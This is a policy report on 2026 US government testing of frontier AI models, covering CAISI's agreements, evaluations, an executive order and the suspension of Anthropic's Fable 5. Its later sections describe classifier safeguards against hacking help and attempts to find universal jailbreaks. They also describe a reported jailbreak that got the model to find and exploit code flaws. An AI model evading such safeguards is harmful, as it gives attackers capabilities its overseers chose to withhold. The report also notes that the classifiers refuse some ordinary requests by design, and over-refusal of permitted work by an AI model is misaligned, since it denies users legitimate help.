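The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. It assigns every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

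p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6, which is about 200 points ahead, should solve it about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

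CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly, so a faulty set-up probably didn't cause the gap. Most of the gap seems to come from the choice of tests, since DeepSeek picked the ones it reported, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results. American developers also choose which scores to advertise, which is a good argument for outside testing of their models too.

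The hacking result is less solid than the overall score. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 tasks and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set. CAISI described two of its tests as held out, meaning that developers couldn't have trained on the answers, but the hacking test wasn't one of them, so some of the models may have been trained on solutions. CAISI also limited each model to one million weighted tokens, and a patient attacker could use far more.

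A single score per model also hides differences between fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics contest but did clearly worse on hacking. The eight-month lag is an average across all five fields, and AISI later put the model four to seven months behind on hacking alone. The hacking results would be more useful than the average to an official worried about cyberattacks.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where it could compare their costs. Cost matters for hacking because finding a flaw can take a thousand attempts, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD showed.

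An evaluation of a new Google or xAI model would presumably use similar tasks and statistics. But the company would have to provide access and might remove the model's safeguards first, and experts from other agencies might add classified tests. None of the published tests used a simulated company network like AISI's, so they show much less about whether a model can carry out a whole attack. CAISI may have unpublished tests of this kind.

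### What the public doesn't know

The legal form of the agreements is unclear because NIST called them only "agreements" in May. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, but CAISI has since used other kinds of document. NIST lists a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government.

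NIST didn't say how long before release CAISI gets a model. A few days might be enough to run a standard set of tests, but the company would have little time to fix any serious problems. If CAISI had several weeks, it could design new tests for an unexpected ability.

It's also unclear which models the agreements cover. NIST referred to evaluation before models are "publicly available", but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and never offered it to the public. A company could do the same, or use a powerful model only internally, and argue that it had released nothing. The agreements may address this, but outsiders can't check. Nor can they tell whether the agreements cover updates, which can make an existing model considerably better at hacking.

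Least is known about what would happen after a bad test result. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* pointed out that the administration had disclosed no controls it would impose on a model with alarming results, and NIST mentioned only the voluntary improvements.

Nothing that CAISI or the companies announced lets CAISI stop or delay a release. The agreements are voluntary, and The Next Web reported that the companies can withdraw at any time. The texts are secret, so The Next Web presumably inferred this from the agreements being voluntary, but no official has contradicted it.

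The government had other ways to put pressure on a developer. Shortly before the announcement, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* put the number at 70 and attributed the objection to national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these organisations and the government. Neither article connected the objection to a CAISI test. Officials could therefore try to restrict a model without using the agreements, even if its developer cooperated fully with CAISI.

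### Is a voluntary scheme enough?

The most obvious criticism is that CAISI is too small. The May agreements raised the number of companies with announced deals from two to five, and each company releases several models a year. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026), which is consistent with Gold's figure of under $15 million. Either amount is far less than the companies spend on a single frontier model. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies through TRAINS, but those agencies need them too.

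Secrecy is a more complicated problem. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST's news list includes only about half a dozen, mostly of Chinese models. The only one listed as a pre-deployment evaluation dates from the Biden years. Americans can therefore read more about the dangers their government found in DeepSeek's models than in Google's.

In June, after reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) argues that open results help other researchers and strengthen the field. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had also warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves room to withhold some results.

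There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers, and companies might share less if their rivals could read the results. But AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement, and Anthropic kept working with AISI. CAISI could surely publish similar scores after a company releases a model, leaving out the hacking methods.

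The critics' third complaint, that testing is voluntary, also divided the administration. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage in which an unnamed source said some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought testing "needs to be mandatory". The Associated Press made a comparison with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISI only tests AI models, and only when the developer agrees.

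Commerce Department officials defended the voluntary approach, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. They argued that companies cooperate because they trust a civilian office, and that moving the tests to the intelligence agencies would drive them away. Other countries might also come to see American safety testing as a weapon. This argument is as much about who should do the testing as about whether it should be compulsory, since Congress could give a civilian office legal powers. But trust does matter, because a law could force a company to hand over a model but could not as easily make its engineers explain the model's oddities or prepare a good version without safeguards.

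*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued that compulsory tests would slow American developers while foreign rivals carried on, and that large companies might use them to shut out open-source competitors. It preferred tests that came from the market. Slowing American developers is a real drawback, although a short, fixed testing period would limit the delay. The case for market tests is less convincing, because buyers mainly want to know whether a model does their work well, and most of the people at risk from a hacking model are not its buyers.

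The voluntary scheme seems well suited to telling the government what is coming and to fixing flaws that a company would want to fix anyway. It is weakest when a test reveals a serious danger in a very profitable product, because the company then has the strongest reason to disagree with CAISI.

### The announcement disappears

CAISI took down NIST's announcement on Friday 8 May, about three days after it went up, according to the Washington Post report that Uren cited. The removal became widely known the following Monday through Rozen's Reuters story, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. That afternoon the old link led to the error message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and later it redirected to CAISI's website. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House didn't immediately respond to Reuters, which couldn't establish why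 the page had been removed.

Nobody in government seems to have explained the page's removal on the record. The Post attributed it to "sensitivity" at the White House. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff were told to delete the page but didn't know why. In August, sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order on AI that Trump planned to sign.

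These accounts are compatible, and the timing supports them. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration sharply split over whether intelligence agencies should do more to evaluate AI models. The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Commerce Department opposed it. NIST's announcement had described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. Lutnick had given CAISI that role a year earlier, but in May 2026 other officials were trying to change it, and a new statement on a government website would have made the role look settled.

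The deletion doesn't show that the agreements ended. The Next Web thought the redirect to CAISI's website suggested they were still in place, but this is weak evidence because websites often redirect dead links to the nearest working page. Gold provided more useful evidence, reporting that in August much of the industry still thought CAISI should be the government's main contact for AI companies, partly because of its "existing agreements". None of the three companies appears to have announced that it was withdrawing.

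NIST doesn't seem to have restored the page. In early December, its list of CAISI news still included the DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May but not the agreements announced on 5 May. The text survived, partly because NIST had emailed the opening paragraphs to subscribers.

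## Whether Mythos caused the agreements

NIST didn't mention Mythos in the announcement it later deleted. It linked the agreements to Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, both from the summer of 2025. But most press reports mentioned Mythos, and within days at least one writer was saying it had triggered the agreements.

"Mythos caused the agreements" could mean that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would never have signed without it, or that they would have signed later. Alternatively, Mythos may have affected only how officials and journalists presented agreements that would have come at the same time without it. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily count against the others. For example, the Action Plan shows that the government already wanted such agreements, but not that it would have had them by May.

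### What the press wrote

Reuters made Mythos more prominent as it revised its story during the day. *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US government*, an early version by Soni that the Miami Herald carried at 9:01 that morning, opened with the companies giving the government early access to their models. It mentioned Mythos only in the third paragraph, as one of several systems that had "created a stir". In the first sentence of the final version, Rozen and Soni wrote that the companies had agreed "as U.S. officials grow alarmed by the hacking capabilities" of Mythos. They also added that the agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, which is the best reason to doubt that Mythos caused them.

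"As" means only that two things happened at the same time, though many readers will take it as an explanation. Bloomberg also used the word in a story that Claims Journal carried, writing that the agreements "are being unveiled as Anthropic's Mythos system rattles U.S. officials". That sentence describes when the agreements were announced, and the companies could have been negotiating for months by then.

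In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold wrote for CNN that the partnership "comes after" Mythos had pushed concerns about cybersecurity to a tipping point. Gold said that Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models, but not that it had caused the agreements. The only outside expert in the article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, didn't discuss why the companies had signed. Ji said that CAISI had less staff and computing power than the big technology companies, and that the partnerships could make testing easier by providing more resources.

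The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) used the word "follows" to link the agreements to alarm about frontier systems in general. It reported that the push for oversight had accelerated "in recent months" amid the controversy over Anthropic and Mythos. The public had known about Mythos for less than six weeks, so some of that push must have had another cause, perhaps the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

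Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) didn't mention Mythos and linked the agreements to the Action Plan. It also described them as a renegotiated deal with the three companies. If that were right, all three would have had earlier agreements with CAISI, and Mythos would explain much less. But this is probably a misreading, because the "previously announced partnerships" that NIST described as renegotiated were those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

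Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* uses the word "catalyst" about the compulsory review that the White House was reportedly considering, not about the voluntary agreements. The article treats the two as separate schemes that would run in parallel.

By 9 May, the Tech Jacks Solutions company blog had gone much further. Its post *Mythos Made It Mandatory* described the agreements as "directly triggered" by Mythos and suggested that AISI's evaluation of the model had driven the decision. The post attributes this to reporting by CNBC and Just Security but quotes neither, and it later qualifies the claim with "if that causal chain holds". The title is also wrong, since the agreements are voluntary. The post is no evidence about why the companies signed, though it does show how quickly reports that one event came after another can become a claim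 that the first caused the second.

None of the news reports from 5 May stated that Mythos had caused the agreements. Reuters, CNN and Bloomberg each reported that officials were worried about Mythos and considering stricter measures, and that three more companies had agreed to testing.

### The 28 days

CAISI announced the agreements 28 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It had announced no new agreement with a major American developer in the previous 20 months, though the Action Plan had called for such partnerships more than nine months earlier.

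The timing is evidence that Mythos affected at least the date of the announcement. If an announcement was bound to come in the year after the Action Plan, and every day was equally likely, a rough estimate of the chance that it would fall in the four weeks after Mythos is 28 in 365, or about 8%. An announcement within about a month would be far more likely if Mythos made officials or companies hurry.

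A change of leadership at CAISI may also help explain the timing. Chris Fall took over less than two weeks before the announcement. The office may well have put off important announcements until it had a settled director, and a new director may want something to announce. The first two agreements came about nine months after the Commerce Department opened the institute in November 2023, and the next three came a little over nine months after the Action Plan. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a nine-month gap doesn't suggest that the effort had stalled until Mythos revived it.

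The 28-day gap is also between the two announcements. NIST did not say when the companies signed, so they may have done so days or weeks before 5 May. Their lawyers had to agree terms for handing over unreleased products and for testing in classified settings. Four weeks would be quick for one large company and very quick for three, so the talks probably began before 7 April.

Even that wouldn't rule Mythos out, because some of those involved knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic was reportedly warning senior officials by early March, and some Glasswing partners, perhaps including Google and Microsoft, had early access. The talks would clearly be independent of Mythos only if they began in February or earlier.

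### The change of policy

A second reason to think Mythos caused the agreements is that the administration seemed to reverse itself. Axios called the agreements "a sharp change" from the White House's habit of putting rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recalled that in early 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that the future would be won "by building", not by worrying about safety. Fifteen months into Trump's term, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for new models. Axios said the shift was "accelerated" by models that can find security flaws very quickly, and named Mythos as the first to cause panic.

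This is good evidence that Mythos changed the debate about compulsory vetting. It is much weaker evidence that Mythos caused the CAISI agreements, because they extended testing that the administration had never stopped.

The officials who became most involved because of Mythos also worked outside the Commerce Department, which is responsible for CAISI. Bloomberg named Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross of the White House and Scott Bessent of the Treasury. The White House reportedly had the announcement of the agreements deleted after three days. That would be strange if the agreements were its response to Mythos, and makes more sense if the Commerce Department had been working on them separately.

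That separation could have given the department a reason to hurry. Cairncross's office (ONCD) wanted the intelligence agencies to do more of the testing, and announcing three new partners would have been a good way to defend CAISI's position. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that the announcement reinforced CAISI's role as "the right institutional home" for this work. No official has described such a motive, so this is a guess, but it would explain how Mythos could have brought the announcement forward without anyone at CAISI treating the agreements as a response to Mythos.

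No named official appears to have said that Mythos led to the agreements. Fall said that they would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment", which could be a reference to Mythos or standard press-release language. Other officials had spoken in April about Mythos and about the government's role in general.

NIST's silence about Mythos isn't strong evidence that something else caused the agreements. The government was fighting Anthropic in court and had tried to ban its products, so a federal agency had little reason to credit the company with inspiring a new policy. Government announcements also tend to credit the president's plans, whatever prompted the decision. The Action Plan is evidence of another cause because it called for such partnerships, and that evidence would be just as strong if NIST hadn't mentioned the plan.

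### What the companies were doing before Mythos

Google DeepMind was already letting the British institute AISI test its models under a voluntary agreement, Fortune (2025) reported in December, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced that month that it was expanding the partnership. This weakens the claim that the companies would never have signed without Mythos, because a company that had accepted British government testers was unlikely to object in principle to American ones.

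xAI had worked with CAISI's parent agency. In a risk policy dated August 2025, xAI (2025) listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should refuse to help, such as getting round controls on dangerous materials. It had identified them "in close collaboration" with experts from NIST and three other organisations. This shows contact with the government well before Mythos, though not necessarily with CAISI and not about hacking. On hacking, xAI was fairly relaxed at the time. It cited outside assessments that put its models below a human professional and relied on its ordinary refusals to prevent misuse. A model like Mythos would be a good reason to take that risk more seriously.

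Both companies had also given outsiders the kind of access that CAISI wants. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared developers' testing practices in November 2025, partly by surveying the companies. xAI said it had let outside testers use a version of its model without refusal training for more than five weeks. Google had given testers access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters turned off for three to five weeks. Neither company named its testers, whereas OpenAI said that CAISI had examined GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical risks. There is therefore no public sign that CAISI tested Google's or xAI's models before 2026, but it may have been one of the unnamed testers.

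Microsoft's case differs slightly because it announced agreements with CAISI and the UK's AISI on the same day. The Action Plan can't explain the AISI agreement, since the UK had no American pledge to fulfil. Alarm over Mythos might explain both, because it had reached London as well as Washington. But Microsoft was already expanding its testing partnerships. In its blog post, it mentioned work announced in February with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on safety tests in more languages. Preparing two government agreements for the same day also takes planning, so it is less likely that work on them began after 7 April.

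The best argument that Mythos caused the agreements is that all three companies could have signed at any time since August 2024, and didn't. Google's cooperation with AISI strengthens this argument, because the company was willing to work with government testers but still had no announced agreement with the American office. Mythos may have supplied the urgency that was missing, but CAISI's small staff, its change of mission in 2025 and its lack of a permanent legal basis are also plausible reasons for the delay.

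### The earlier White House framework

Axios found some evidence that security officials were moving towards testing before Mythos. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that ONCD was discussing a framework for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. Two unnamed sources said the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos came out.

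This was a separate scheme that came from a different office, gave the main job to the Pentagon, and covered AI that governments use, while CAISI's agreements cover new models that anyone might use. It can't show when CAISI began talking to Google, Microsoft or xAI. But if the source is right, at least two parts of the administration were planning tests before the panic, and they can't have got the idea from Mythos.

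But only one of the two sources said so, and that source was anonymous. People in an office that seems to be scrambling have a reason to say they were already working on the problem. "Before the release" could also mean March, when Anthropic was already warning officials in private. Axios added that it was unclear whether the office would update the framework to account for Mythos and GPT-5.5.

### What the agreements could do about Mythos

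The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI would have been useless as a response to Mythos itself. They gave CAISI no additional access to Mythos or to GPT-5.5, the only other model known to be close to Mythos at hacking, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the office.

The agreements make more sense as preparation for the next model like Mythos. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up before long, and Google and xAI were obvious candidates. An official who had just read about Mythos might well have asked which American companies could build such a model without CAISI seeing it first. Those companies would have included the three that signed in May, along with Meta, which didn't.

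However, the Action Plan had already used much the same reasoning. Mythos made the danger concrete and more immediate, which is a better reason to sign the agreements quickly than to sign them in the first place.

### Why the companies might have signed

None of the three companies has said that Mythos influenced its decision. Microsoft wrote that testing was essential to building trust in AI and could help with the risk of "AI-driven cyberattacks." It didn't name Mythos, although it was one of the few companies with access to the model. Google and xAI gave reporters no reasons, though California Insider noted that Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice president, had confirmed the partnership on LinkedIn.

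One plausible motive is fear of stricter government measures. In its report on the White House's change of position, Axios wrote that the leading labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Axios cited a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without any power to block them. The companies gave CAISI something close to this on 5 May. They might have hoped that a voluntary scheme covering most of the industry would weaken the case for a compulsory one.

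Axios, however, was describing the labs' cooperation with the White House, not their dealings with CAISI. Of the three companies that White House officials briefed in late April, only Google was about to sign with CAISI. A company that first heard about vetting then could hardly have negotiated a whole agreement by 5 May, though it could have accepted the last few clauses of one already under negotiation. Meta had as much to fear from compulsory vetting but did not sign.

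If the companies did sign to avoid compulsory vetting, Mythos would still be an indirect cause of the agreements, because it was the main reason officials were considering vetting.

The companies may also have agreed to testing because it would help them win classified work, a motive that has much less to do with Mythos. In the week before the announcement, the Pentagon said it had agreed with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks. The Washington Examiner's list included Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which, like xAI, is one of Elon Musk's companies. Until then, Claude had been the only AI system allowed in classified settings. The Pentagon turned to other companies after a quarrel with Anthropic that began months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. A company entering that market would benefit from having government experts test its models, especially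 when the agreement provides for classified testing. Nobody has reported a link between the two sets of agreements, but they involved many of the same companies and came within days of each other.

### The most likely answer

The claim that there would have been no agreements without Mythos has the least support. The government had said in writing that it wanted such partnerships, CAISI already had two of them, and all three companies had shown some willingness to work with outside or government testers. The claim would need evidence that a company had refused or that CAISI had stopped asking, and none has come out.

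Mythos clearly affected how journalists reported the agreements, as the two Reuters versions show, but there's no good evidence that it affected only the coverage. The officials who wrote the announcement didn't use Mythos to promote it, so the idea that Mythos only changed how the agreements were presented fits the press better than the government.

The best explanation is that Mythos made the agreements come sooner. This fits the 28 days, the long wait before them, and the pressure on both CAISI and the companies in April, and it doesn't require anyone to have invented a policy in four weeks. The evidence is circumstantial, and Mythos may have sped up the agreements by a few weeks or many months. It's also quite possible that the agreements were nearly finished in March and would have appeared in May anyway.

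The best evidence would be the dates of the negotiations, which nobody involved appears to have made public. CAISI and the companies must have emails that show when each first discussed an agreement, as well as dated drafts and signed copies. If Google received a draft in the autumn of 2025, the agreements didn't depend on Mythos. If a draft was left unchanged all winter and then revised several times in April, that would be strong evidence that Mythos sped things up. If the agreements were signed in February, Mythos can only have affected the announcement. If CAISI first wrote to the companies in mid-April, the claim that Mythos was necessary would be much more credible than it is now.

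Drafts could also show which clauses changed. If clauses on hacking or classified testing were added late, that would suggest that Mythos influenced the terms as well as the timing. Messages between the Commerce Department and the White House might show who chose 5 May, and whether anyone mentioned ONCD's rival plans.

Congress could ask for these records, or question Fall and Lutnick under oath. If Burns was briefed on unfinished agreements during his four days in April, he could say how far along they were before Fall arrived. The companies' negotiators could say whether they were thinking about Mythos, the threat of vetting or their Pentagon contracts, but their accounts may be unreliable because people tend to remember their more respectable motives.

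## The executive order and the restrictions on Mythos 5, May and June 2026

On 6 May, the day after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a much stricter kind of testing. He said the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" on new AI models. According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted models that might create vulnerabilities to go through a process and be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

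Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show that the drug is safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review the trial results and approve it. The CAISI agreements gave the government no power to block a model's release. Hassett's remark confirmed on the record that the White House was considering some form of vetting, as the New York Times had reported two days earlier.

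He had also chosen a standard that no AI developer could meet if officials took it literally. Nobody knows how to prove that a model's safeguards will withstand every trick a user might try, whereas a trial can show how often a drug harms patients.

### The letter from Congress

On 13 May, House members from both parties, led by Ohio Republican Bob Latta, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Axios, which saw the letter first, counted 32 signers. The Office of Representative Latta (2026) published the final version, which has 35 signatures.

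The members worried mainly about repairs. They pointed out that nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, and asked Cairncross's office (ONCD) to plan for a large number of similar reports. Somebody would have to receive the reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws were urgent and help the operators of critical infrastructure install the fixes. The members also wanted open-source maintainers to have free or cheap access to such models, and asked whether the government had the legal power to patch other people's systems without consent when an attack was imminent.

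They proposed that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, lead on flaws and repairs, and that CAISI support model testing and the rules for access to models. ONCD would build on "existing CAISI-led interagency evaluation efforts" to spot sudden jumps in ability.

Two of their requests now look far-sighted. They asked for clear and consistent criteria for expanding, limiting or delaying access to a model, citing a report that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. They also asked ONCD to prepare for the release of an American model as capable as Mythos but with weak safeguards. They requested a staff briefing within 30 days, or by 12 June. On that day, the Commerce Department restricted an American model because officials believed its safeguards had failed.

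### How the order changed

The executive order was already late by the time of the letter. Axios attributed the delay to disagreements inside the administration over how aggressive the new rules should be, and to too little time before Trump's trip to China.

Trump was going to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous autumn, was no longer the president's AI adviser but evidently still had influence with him.

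The clearest change was a cut in the government's early access to new models. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The companies had a reasonable case for the cut. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released its successor on 9 June, so a 90-day wait would have been longer than the time between the two models.

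The Washington Times (2026) reported that the scrapped draft had also described the government's screening of AI products as voluntary, and that the signed version explicitly ruled out any reading that would turn early access into a licence. The draft's critics therefore won a shorter wait and a written assurance, but neither version required companies to take part.

### What Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's systems and to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software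 flaws and distributing fixes. This was close to the congressional letter's first request, though the members had wanted CISA in charge.

The part of the order on testing gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models were above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

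Second, they had to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered, give officials access to the model, and work with them to choose the trusted organisations that would get it early.

The order put duties only on government agencies, so a developer could ignore the framework without breaking any rule in it. Unlike the drug-style approval Hassett had described, the framework was voluntary, and one clause stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

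The executive order allows access for "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer less, and the period is counted back from the day the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The framework would therefore cover a model like Mythos Preview that is never sold to the public, which the CAISI agreements may not. News reports mostly described the 30 days less precisely, as a period before release.

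The threshold covered only hacking, although the Action Plan had also named biological and nuclear dangers. It was based on what a model can do, not on how well its safeguards work, and the order didn't tell officials what to do about a covered model with poor safeguards.

### CAISI loses its place

The Action Plan had put CAISI in the lead on testing frontier models for national security risks, but the order didn't mention CAISI. The three agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

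According to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports attributed this to officials who wanted national security agencies to handle the security side of AI. Their position had some merit, because the NSA knows far more about hacking than a small office in the Commerce Department and is used to handling secrets. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and the newsletter cited a Financial Times report that the agency was using Mythos to do so. An agency that wants powerful hacking models for its own work isn't an ideal judge of when others should have them.

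On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The officials described the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the order.

That reason has some merit, because the order made the new hacking tests classified and somebody had to decide which results were too sensitive to publish. But CAISI had mostly published evaluations of Chinese models that anyone could download and test, so pausing publication protected very few secrets.

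Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, but he didn't object to the NSA's new role. He praised the agency's expertise and wanted the two offices to work together. Transformer was harsher, listing the removal of Collin Burns, the deletion of the May announcement and the halt, and concluding that American vetting of AI models "has little influence over real outcomes".

The pause was either short or incomplete, because CAISI published results on two Chinese models later that summer. But in June, when the government first acted against an AI model already in public use, CAISI, its main testing office, reportedly had orders not to publish its findings.

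### One model, two sets of safeguards

On the day of the Wall Street Journal report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing. They have the same weights, and Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards.

Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and distillation, which means trying to copy the model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards on hacking so that defenders could use the model's full ability.

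Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious. They block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only those harmless requests. Fable 5 therefore sometimes refuses ordinary work, although Anthropic reported that the classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so Anthropic ran others that did. It mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and failed. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was extremely difficult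 but possible.

Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so its release didn't add much to what Glasswing members could already do. In June Anthropic relied on classifiers to keep the public from using that ability, rather than withholding the model from nearly everyone as it had in April.

### The order of 12 June

The trouble started on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

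The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both versions, and that the call cited a national security threat but gave no details. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously, and claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

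The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It obeyed the order but argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything.

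### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials thought the jailbreak was much more serious. They told FOX Business that it had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, and the NSA reportedly believed that users could remove Fable 5's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argued, fairly, that Anthropic itself had decided the version without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so Fable 5 was too dangerous as well if people could easily remove its safeguards.

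The evidence since then mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak got only into the safety margin.

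Anthropic ran its tests in its own defence, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, came to a similar view after reading the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The administration does not appear to have published evidence that the jailbreak unlocked anything only Mythos could do.

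Anthropic's handling of the first few hours is harder to judge. A developer that hears from a major customer and the White House that its safeguards have failed might sensibly pause the product for a day while it checks. Doing so would have hurt Anthropic much less than the shutdown that followed. But if Anthropic's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, officials didn't tell it what was wrong when they asked it to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

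### Whether CAISI had tested the models

The government had known that the models were coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release date several times and that the officials hadn't objected. Anthropic also said that it had spent thousands of hours in total with the US government, AISI and private testers attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

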